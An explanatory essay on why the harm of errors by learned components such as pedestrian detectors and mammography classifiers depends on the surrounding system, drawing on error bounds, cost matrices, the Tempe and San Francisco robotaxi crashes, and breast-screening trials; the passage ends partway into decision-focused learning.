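# Why the harm of a learned component's error depends on system context

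## Learned components, loss functions and the actions that follow a prediction

A learned component is one part of a larger system, and engineers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for it. The object detector in a self-driving car is a learned component, as is software that scores mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for signs of cancer. The data consist of examples, each pairing an input with a label, the answer that someone has recorded as correct. A loss function compares each prediction with its label and gives a number, which is higher for worse predictions. Training adjusts the component until the average of these numbers is low. Testing measures the average again on examples that were not used in training.

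A prediction causes harm only through what follows from it, for example when a car fails to brake or a tumour goes untreated for another two years. By then, other software, machines and people have acted on the prediction or overruled it. Training and testing leave out most of this context, meaning everything that affects the outcome besides the prediction and the label.

### One frame through a driving system

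*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software for vehicles, describes the usual design as a chain of sensing, perception, planning and control, with perception divided into detection, tracking and prediction. The widely used platforms Autoware and Apollo divide perception this way.

When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, a self-driving car's camera captures the scene in a single frame, as a grid of pixel values. The detector searches the grid and outputs a box and a class for each object, here "pedestrian". The tracker matches the box to boxes from earlier frames to identify the same object over time. A prediction module estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. The planner, the software that chooses the car's movement, uses these outputs to compute a path that respects safety constraints and still leads towards the destination.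 *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing driving systems, describes the final step, in which the control module converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The detector is near the start of the chain, and its labels are boxes that someone has drawn around each pedestrian in recorded frames. The loss function compares the detector's boxes with the drawn ones. As Stratil and colleagues note, every module in this design has its own objective and metric, so the tracker and the prediction module have separate labels and losses. None of the modules' labels, losses or metrics includes what the brakes did.

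Components pass little information along the chain from input to action. A detector typically passes on a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene, a limitation that Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. The detector's mistakes still affect the components after it. If it misses a pedestrian, the tracker has nothing to match in that frame, and unless the tracker carries the pedestrian over from earlier frames, the planner computes a path as if no one were there.

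Instead of using a chain of separate components, some developers train one network to plan a path directly from sensor data. Research groups and companies, including Wayve and NVIDIA, are increasingly adopting these end-to-end systems. The loss is then computed on the planned path, often by comparing it with the path a human driver took. This is closer to the vehicle's action, but it still doesn't measure what would have happened to anyone on the road if the vehicle had followed the planned path.

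### One scan through a screening programme

In Germany's breast screening programme, which invites women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they hold a consensus conference with a head radiologist. If the finding still looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further imaging, and some of those women have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women who were followed through these steps. Of every 1,000, the programme recalled 41.9, doctors took biopsies from about 10, and 6.2 turned out to have cancer.

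The classifier in that study first gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious the images are. Two thresholds then determine what the software shows the radiologist. It tags low-scoring examinations, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent or so, it raises an alert, but only after the radiologist has read the images and found nothing. The same score would have quite different consequences if the thresholds were set elsewhere or if no radiologist read the images.

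Among the 260,739 women in the group with AI support, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert, and 2,233 alerts appeared on screen. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged normal to the consensus conference, and 20 of those women had cancer. The software misclassified those 20 examinations, but the women's cancers were still diagnosed.

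The labels here come from later in the process than those in the driving case. The developers took them ("normal", "benign" or "malignant") from radiology reports, radiologists' annotations and biopsy results, and used later screening rounds to confirm the normal ones. The classifier's training therefore draws on medical outcomes, but its loss function compares an output with a label and has no term for whether a second reader would have caught the mistake or how fast the tumour was growing.

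### What the loss function measures

A learned component f takes an input x, whose label is y, and outputs a prediction f(x). The simplest loss function for classification is the zero-one loss, which is 0 when f(x) equals y and 1 otherwise. Detectors and other components often train on more complex functions that also measure how far off a prediction is, but the zero-one loss is enough to show the problem.

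What an engineer would like to know is the average loss over all the inputs the component will meet, each counted as often as it occurs:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

The E stands for that average, or expectation, over a distribution of inputs and labels. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proves that, with the zero-one loss, R(f) equals the error rate, which is the probability that the component is wrong on a randomly drawn input. Engineers cannot compute this rate directly because it covers inputs that nobody has collected yet, so they estimate it by averaging the loss over a test sample.

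A classifier with two possible answers can be wrong in two ways. A false positive reports something that is absent, such as cancer in a healthy woman or a pedestrian on an empty road. A false negative misses something that is present. The zero-one loss function assigns a loss of 1 to each type of error.

An error rate that counts every error equally can mostly reflect the more common kind of error. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, in which software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Screening with this support caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer. These results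 are for radiologists and software together. Per 1,000 women in the supported group, there were roughly 15 false positives and 1.55 false negatives, which were cancers found after a clear screen, usually before the next one was due. The combined error rate was about 1.7 percent. Halving the false positives would reduce that rate by about 45 percent, compared with about 5 percent for halving the false negatives.

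In the University of Copenhagen textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) describes a loss function as encoding how much the user cares about different mistakes. Seldin calls the zero-one loss a convenient general choice that may be wrong for a given application. An engineer can replace it with a cost matrix, a table that assigns a loss to each combination of prediction and true class. Most of the literature on two-class problems, including Seldin's book, uses the zero-one loss.

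### What a generalization bound guarantees

A test sample might be lucky. Engineers who measure an error rate of 3 percent on it want to know how far the true rate could lie from 3 percent, and a generalization bound is a theorem that answers this, with a stated probability. For a single fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, the standard result is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. With n independent samples, it limits the chance that the measured error and the true error differ by more than t:

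P(|measured error − R(f)| > t) ≤ 2exp(−2nt²)

The situation is that of someone flipping a biased coin to find out its bias. Every test example is a flip that comes up "wrong" with probability R(f), and the more flips there are, the less likely it becomes that the observed share strays far from the true one. With 10,000 examples and t set at 0.02, the right-hand side is 2exp(−8), or about 0.0007. A measured error of 3 percent then puts the true error between 1 and 5 percent, by a procedure that goes wrong in fewer than one in a thousand draws of the sample. (The probability belongs to the draw. The true error is a fixed number.)

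Halving the tolerance t requires four times as many samples, because the required number is inversely proportional to t². Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives the example of a camera system that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing. For a tolerance of 0.012 and a failure chance of one in a thousand, the inequality requires 26,393 independent samples. Some medical studies, by contrast, have very few patients. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, argues that researchers should report an upper limit on the true error and not the measured accuracy alone. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured error and fails with probability at most δ. For a test on 100 scans at 95 percent confidence, this margin is 12 percentage points.

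The inequality has conditions, but none of them restrict the type of model f or the shape of the distribution. It holds for a deep neural network as well as for a rule of thumb, which is a large part of its appeal.

The proof requires the samples to be independent. Seldin adds that one can construct dependent quantities whose average never converges to the true mean. Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so 26,393 frames from an afternoon's driving are worth far fewer than 26,393 independent samples. Pai acknowledges that the frames from the runway camera are correlated.

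The test data must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the component will receive in use. A test on summer roads gives a bound on the error only for summer roads. If the inputs drift after deployment, the theorem gives no bound for the new distribution, though it still holds for the old one.

The loss must have a known upper limit. For losses that range from 0 to B rather than 0 to 1, the exponent becomes −2nt²/B². If the largest possible loss is 100 times as large, the same absolute precision therefore requires 10,000 times as many samples. The zero-one loss avoids this increase because it assigns the same value to every mistake.

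Finally, "single fixed model" means that nobody used the test sample to choose f. The formula does not apply to a model fitted to the same data, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains, but it does apply when the test set is separate. If engineers compare two models on the test set and keep the better one, the test set is no longer separate, and that model's score is biased in its favour. Other bounds cover models selected on the same sample, but their margin is wider and grows with the richness of the set of candidates.

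### Frequency, severity and hazard

If all the conditions hold, the bound with the zero-one loss limits how often the component is wrong. Severity, or how bad the outcome of an error is, is a separate quantity. Aviation regulators set limits on the two together, requiring worse effects to be rarer. In the guidance that Pai cites, a condition with "minor" effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur with a probability of one in a thousand per flight hour. Converting an error rate per image into a rate per flight hour requires knowing how many signs an aircraft passes and what the rest of the system does with a missed image. In Pai's example, the software examines twelve images in a row and confirms a sign once six of them show it, so a single miss does not necessarily suppress the warning.

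Safety engineers use the concept of a hazard to describe what comes between a component's error and an injury. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. "Loss" here means a death, an injury or a wrecked vehicle, and is unrelated to a loss function. One of the handbook's examples of a hazard is a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. A hazard does not always lead to harm. For example, a chemical plant can release toxic material while the wind is blowing away from the town. The failure of a single part, such as the brakes, is a possible cause of a hazard but not a hazard itself. Analysts who use this method start with the hazards and derive requirements for the parts from them.

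By the same reasoning, a missed pedestrian is a possible cause of a hazard. The detector outputs no box, the planner keeps the car at speed, and the car comes too close to a person at the kerb. Only that last state is the hazard. Whether a collision follows depends on whether the person steps out, and its severity depends largely on the car's speed. The sequence can stop at any point if the tracker still holds the pedestrian from earlier frames, a radar has detected them, or the car was already stopping. In the screening programme, the corresponding hazard might be a woman with a growing tumour going home with a clear result. A second radiologist can prevent this, and the harm to her depends on the tumour and the date of her next scan.

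The risk R(f) does not include the actions that follow a prediction. A manufacturer could satisfy every condition of Hoeffding's inequality, with tens of thousands of independent samples from the relevant roads, and show with high confidence that its detector is wrong on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. We could not infer from that limit alone how much harm the errors would cause.

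## Why the same error rate can go with very different harm

To see how harm can vary while the error rate stays the same, let H(f(x), y, c) be the harm when the component outputs f(x), the correct answer is y and the context is c. Some of the context is fixed for a given system, such as the rules in a car's planner, and this part determines the shape of the function H. The rest varies from case to case, such as the car's speed or a pedestrian's position, and c stands for it. The expected harm is the average of H over all the cases the system meets:

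E[H] = E[H(f(x), y, c)]

The error rate e, which equals R(f) under the zero-one loss, is an average over only inputs and labels. Two manufacturers can therefore install the same detector, measure the same error rate and cause very different amounts of harm. H differs if one manufacturer's planner brakes for any object ahead and the other's brakes only for objects of a known class. The distribution of c differs if one fleet drives at 25 mph and the other at 45 mph.

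Suppose for now that correct predictions do no harm. The expected harm is then the error rate multiplied by the average harm of an error:

E[H] = e × E[H | error]

A test with the zero-one loss measures e and gives no information about the other factor. If H_max is the worst harm that a single error can do, all that follows from the error rate is

E[H] ≤ e × H_max

This limit is useful when all errors are about equally bad, but when a few errors kill someone and most do no harm, the limit is so high that it rules out very little.

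### A detector that misses 1 percent of objects

Suppose that a detector misses 1 percent of objects and that 1 percent of objects lie in the vehicle's path. A miss causes 10,000 units of harm if the object is in the path and 1 unit if it is elsewhere.

If misses are independent of position, 1 percent of them fall in the path. The average harm per miss is then 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 100.99 units, and the expected harm per object is 0.01 × 100.99, or about 1.01. If no misses fall in the path, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If all of them do, the detector misses every object that the car is about to hit, and the expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which equals e × H_max. The error rate is 1 percent in all three cases, but the expected harm is 10,000 times as high in the worst case as in the best.

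A covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, accounts for the difference. Let s(c) be the cost of a miss in context c. Then

E[H] = e × E[s(c)] + Cov(miss, s(c))

The first term is 1.01 in every version of the example. The covariance is zero when misses are independent of position, about −1 when they all fall outside the path and about +99 when they all fall inside it. In practice it could be negative, because nearby objects fill more of the image and are generally easier to detect. It could also be positive, because a car's own body can hide a person from its sensors at the closest range, as happened in San Francisco in 2023.

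A lower error rate can even go with more harm. A detector that misses 2 percent of objects, none of them in the path, has an expected harm of 0.02. One that misses 0.1 percent, all of them in the path, has an expected harm of 10, which is 500 times as much.

Testers could try to measure the harm directly, but its wide range means they would need a very large sample. With losses between 0 and 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 380 million independent objects to estimate the expected harm to within 1 unit with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. Testers need far fewer objects if they test those inside and outside the path separately and report two miss rates. This works here because the context is a single yes-or-no fact that testers can record. Position is only a rough guide to what a real planner would do, so some researchers score errors by the planner's response instead. In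 the two accidents below, the context also included software rules, split-second timing and the attention of a human supervisor.

### Tempe, 2018: a changing class and a one-second pause

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving software, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

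Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the positions recorded before the change. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one.

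| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
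| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The radar first detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away, but a test on single frames would have recorded a series of wrong classes. These errors mattered because the software discarded her earlier positions each time the class changed, and those positions would have shown something moving across the road. The goals also contributed. Whenever the class stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted travel along the left lane, as it would for any vehicle or bicycle there, so even a steady wrong class might have led to a wrong predicted path.

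At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, but another rule, a one-second pause that Uber called action suppression, delayed the response. The car did not brake during the pause, so that the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it had added the pause because false alarms could cause the car to make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began, and the car travelled about 60 feet during the pause.

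Even at the start of the pause, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. The software was not designed to brake fully just to make a collision less severe. So after the pause it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The SUV also had Volvo's emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber regarded the two systems as incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. For the investigation, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace, so the real result might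 have been worse. Still, it suggests that with Volvo's braking switched on, the woman would probably have survived even if Uber's classifier had made exactly the same errors.

Uber later changed both rules. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber removed the pause and allowed full braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second employee in each car and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. But it also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the new rules would have helped with the old classifier. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without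 the pause, but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

### San Francisco, 2023: a frontal impact classed as a side impact

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports published by Cruise. The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. One twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

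Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule behind this second movement. After a collision, one part of the software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, based on who was involved, how severe the collision seemed and where the impact was. The software classified this frontal impact as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over. Pulling over may well be sensible after another car scrapes the side of the taxi, but here it meant driving with a person underneath. If the rule had been to stay put after every collision until someone checked the scene, the same misclassification would not have led to the dragging.

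Other parts of the context also affected the outcome. According to Cruise, a map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car's body partly hid the woman from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and Koopman lists this as one reason for the misclassification. The dragging ended because her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin, which triggered a slow stop. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

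The accident also casts doubt on the assumption that correct predictions do no harm. Several seconds earlier, the woman had walked across the taxi's lane, and the software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way before the car arrived. Because of that prediction, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane, and it was still gaining speed shortly before it hit her. Koopman argues that accelerating towards a pedestrian leaves less time to react to surprises and may have broken California's traffic rules. When correct predictions contribute to harm, the expected harm can exceed e × H_max, and even a component that is never wrong can cause harm.

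Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and updated the part that handled collisions. It said a car with the update would have stayed where it was. That part both classified the impact and chose the response, and Cruise's recall report does not specify which function the update changed. There is little evidence from the road on how well the update worked. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) noted that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of its software was still driving on public roads. Koopman recommends a broader change, in which a car would wait briefly for remote staff after a collision and would not move until it had located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it.

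### The Swedish trial: radiologists who can catch a miss

In breast screening, hours or days pass between the software's output and any decision about the patient, so someone else can look at the same scan. In the Swedish trial that Gommers and colleagues reported, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan, and whether they could see the software's marks on it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported interim results for about 40,000 women in the group with AI support:

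| Score | Radiologists | Marks on the image | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |

If the software gives a score of 3 to a woman who has cancer, only one radiologist will read her scan. That radiologist will see no marks on it and will know that her risk score is low. Even so, the radiologist may notice the tumour, or may recall the woman because she has reported a lump, which the score does not take into account. Reported symptoms prompted about a quarter of the recalls among women with scores from 1 to 9.

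Radiologists found the six cancers in the lowest band despite the low scores. If nobody had read those scans, the software would have made the same six errors, but all six women would have been told their scans were clear. Finding the cancers took about 30,000 readings, or one cancer for every 5,000 scans, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads the scans that the software classes as low risk. About two-thirds of examinations had no human reader, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The abstract on cancer.fr (2026) reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent and that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8 percent. These figures do not show how many cancers were in the unread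 scans, because those cancers are found only later. The team cautioned that leaving so many scans unread calls for additional quality checks, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

The reading arrangement also determines whether a false positive leads to a recall. The Swedish software flagged roughly the riskiest 1 percent of examinations, and the trial's instructions told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false positive. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software flagged 655 women and that radiologists recalled 38.9 percent of them. Some proposals for using AI in screening would recall all such women automatically, which in this trial would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110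 that the radiologists made.

The final results compare 53,043 women in the group with AI support with 52,872 whose scans two radiologists read without it.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, after a clear screen | 82 | 93 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers found later, known as interval cancers, which was 12 percent lower with AI support. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial had set out to show that the rate would not be more than 20 percent higher with AI support, and it succeeded, even though the AI group had 44 percent fewer readings and more than nine in ten women in that group had only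 one radiologist read their scans.

Hernström and colleagues contrast their 29 percent increase in detection with two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which combining AI with a single radiologist raised detection by only 4 to 5 percent. They suggest that differences in the software and in how it was used could both explain the gap. The trial took place in one country with one AI system, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Less experienced readers might catch fewer of the software's misses. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a trial launched in England in November 2026 is set to involve nearly 700,000 women, which should provide much more data.

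Correct detections can also do harm here, because some early cancers would never have caused the woman any trouble, and treating them harms her without benefit. The group with AI support had 23 more cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. About half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, which are likely to become invasive, and none was in the lowest grade. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate-grade cases could add to overtreatment, though there were few of them.

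### What the harm of an error depends on

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop held that February, records a consensus that both safety and the degree of harm from unsafe actions depend on context. Participants agreed that the same action could be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophic failure in another. This is the view of invited researchers and not an experimental finding, but it matches the accident records and the screening data. The report leaves open how to write context-dependent safety requirements that software can still check.

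The harm an error causes depends most obviously on the physical situation. In one of the workshop's examples, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. On the road, speed matters a great deal because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. When Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, it reduced the energy at top speed by more than two-thirds. This would make most of the detector's errors less dangerous, even with the same detector.

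The downstream rules that turn a prediction into an action can make an error harmless or deadly. These rules usually exist for a good reason. Uber's pause protected people from unnecessary sudden braking, and Cruise's pullover kept traffic moving. Changing a rule to make one kind of error less harmful can therefore make another kind more harmful. A car that brakes immediately for every possible hazard is safer when the hazard is real, but its false positives are more likely to cause a rear-end collision.

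The harm an error causes depends on when it occurs and how long it persists, because a system rarely acts on a single prediction. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of frames, and the car will brake in time if it detects the pedestrian in any one of three frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. If whatever causes a miss in one frame, such as a dark coat at night, causes it in all three, the chance is one in a hundred, even though the error rate per frame is the same. Timing matters because the system has time to correct a wrong class five seconds before impact, but almost none one second before.

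A human backup can catch errors only if the person is paying attention and has enough time. In Tempe, the operator had looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Improving the component can therefore make each remaining error more harmful, because the person supervising it has less reason to watch. In San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the woman. The Swedish radiologists had to read every scan and had time to do so, but they could see the software's scores, so their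 judgement was not independent of it. The trial's designers intended the scores to influence the radiologists, and found no increase in false positives. However, Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could over time rely too much on the software.

Wider deployment multiplies whatever harm remains. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a single car driving 10,000 miles a year would average one such collision every 1,000 to 10,000 years, while a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would average one to ten annually. Cars in a fleet also share their software, so their errors are not independent. The workshop's report compares one bad driver with a whole fleet that chooses unsafe actions because of the same fault.

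## The view that the cost of each mistake belongs in the loss function

The most direct way to make a loss function reflect harm is to assign larger losses to more harmful mistakes. If the loss for each prediction equals the resulting harm, then the average loss R(f) equals the average harm E[H], so a bound on the average loss also bounds the average harm. Hoeffding's inequality can provide this bound if the loss has an upper limit, even when the loss depends on speed, position or anything else that testers can record.

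Supporters can add that engineers who report an error rate adopt a set of costs, intentionally or not, and often without asking whether those costs suit the application. The standard error rate assigns the same cost to every mistake. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the separate classes, assigns a higher cost to a mistake when its true class is rarer.

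If all errors had equal costs, the screening in the Swedish trial would absurdly rank below a programme that cleared every woman without looking at a single scan. Of the 53,043 women in the group with AI support, 420 had a cancer that was found at screening or later, so clearing everyone would give an error rate of 0.8 percent, about half that of the real programme. If a false positive instead costs 1 unit and a missed cancer costs 50, clearing everyone would cost about 396 units per 1,000 women, compared with about 92 for the trial's screening. Halving the trial's false positives would then reduce its total cost by 8 percent, and halving its missed cancers would reduce it by 42 percent. With equal costs, halving the false positives would reduce the total far more than halving the missed cancers.

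### Cost matrices and the threshold rule

The standard theory comes from the computer scientist Charles Elkan. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the starting point is a cost matrix. For a detector that must decide whether to report a pedestrian, it might look like this:

| | No pedestrian there | Pedestrian there |
|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | 0 | 50 |
| Report a pedestrian | 1 | 0 |

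The best answer is the one with the lowest expected cost, which need not be the most probable one. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is there, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Reporting a pedestrian costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and reporting nothing costs p × c_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, reporting is cheaper whenever

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

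If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 50, the detector should report a pedestrian whenever the probability that one is present exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. At a probability of 3 percent, reporting costs 0.97 units on average and not reporting costs 1.5, so the detector should report a pedestrian even though there is a 97 percent chance that none is there. With equal costs, the threshold is 50 percent. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 20 and 1,000 lead to the same decisions as 1 and 50.

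Correct decisions sometimes have costs too, so Elkan's full formula uses the extra cost of each mistake over the correct decision. If braking for a real pedestrian also costs 1 unit because it jolts the passengers, a miss costs 49 units more than a detection, and the threshold rises slightly, to 1/50.

One way to build the costs into training is to reweight the examples. Elkan proves that a learner which normally uses a threshold of 50 percent will use a threshold p* instead if the weight of each negative example is multiplied by p*/(1 − p*). In the pedestrian case this factor is 1/50, so fifty images of empty road count as much as one image with a pedestrian. But Elkan also argues that reweighting has little effect on the classifiers produced by Bayesian learning and decision trees, two standard methods of the time. At least for those methods, Elkan's paper, the best known on cost-sensitive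 learning, recommends keeping costs out of the training loss and using them when choosing the action. The learner is trained on the data as they are, and the threshold is applied afterwards to the estimated probabilities, which works only if those probabilities are calibrated.

Bounding harm also requires more from a cost matrix than setting a threshold does. Elkan gives the example of a German loan dataset whose published matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two cases. The 1 represents a lost profit. Measured from a fixed baseline, every refusal should cost 0 and every repaid loan should count as a gain of 1. Both versions lead the bank to refuse applicants whose probability of default is above one in six, but they give different totals. Under the fixed baseline, the bank loses 4 units with one customer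 in each of the matrix's four cells and gains 4 units with four customers who borrow and repay, a difference of 8. The published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6, so a bank using it could make the right decisions and still misjudge how much money it stood to lose.

### Each cell is an average

The harm of a mistake varies with the context, but a cost matrix has only one number for each kind of mistake. That number is at best an average:

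C(i, j) = E[H(i, j, c) | prediction i, true class j]

A new planner, speed limit or population can therefore make the old number wrong even if the detector stays the same. If the harm of a miss were proportional to the car's kinetic energy, lowering the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph, as Uber did, would reduce the cost of a miss at top speed from 50 to about 15 and raise the threshold from 2 to 6 percent. If the planner slowed the car gently for doubtful detections instead of braking hard, a false alarm might cost 0.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 2 to 0.2 percent.

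The average harm of a miss also depends on the component itself. For the detector that misses 1 percent of objects, the average ranged from 1 to 10,000 units, depending on where the misses occurred. An engineer who measures this average with last year's detector can't safely apply it to this year's, because the new detector may miss different objects.

Changes in how common each class is are easier to handle. Ferrer writes the expected cost as a sum over combinations of true class and decision. Each term is the product of the combination's cost, the frequency of the class and the share of that class receiving the decision. An analyst can therefore replace the class frequencies in the test data with those expected in use. This is enough if a clinic's patients have cancer more often than the women in the test data but are otherwise similar. It does not account for each missed cancer doing more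 harm, as it might in a group whose tumours grow faster.

Turney, in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, writes that the cost of one kind of mistake may vary with factors such as the individual case, the timing and how other cases are classified. A misdiagnosis, for example, can be worse for an elderly patient.

Turney suggests splitting the classes, for instance into "sick and young" and "sick and elderly", but calls this an imperfect solution when costs vary continuously. Splitting also adds work, because five speed ranges, four distances and a supervisor who is either attentive or not would turn "pedestrian" into 40 classes, each needing its own cost and enough test examples.

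### Costs that differ from one example to the next

Instead of splitting classes, a designer can give each example its own costs. Elkan illustrates this with credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x. Comparing the expected values shows that the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

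(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The threshold is 40 percent for a $10 payment and just under 4 percent for a $1,000 payment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes the same approach in general form, with a separate threshold for each record.

The method works well here because the bank sees the amount before it decides. In many other cases, the costs of a new example are as unknown as its class, and the learner must estimate both, as Elkan wrote in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001). An object detector that receives only an image has no information about what the planner will do next or whether the supervisor is looking at a phone. Its designers could supply some of this information as extra input, but they would have to know beforehand which facts matter.

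Training on such costs is also difficult because the data usually contain only the result of the action taken. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. When a car brakes, its recordings don't show whether it would have crashed if it had carried on. Someone has to estimate the missing cost by simulation or judgement, and any bound on average harm then depends on how good that estimate is.

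### Training on the decision that follows

Decision-focused learning obtains the cost of a prediction from the decision it leads to. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017), a model predicts a list of costs, such as the travel time on every road in a city, and an optimiser then chooses the cheapest available plan. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the predicted costs and w(·) the plan that the optimiser chooses for a given list. The loss is

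c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c)

This is the true cost of the chosen plan minus the true cost of the best one.

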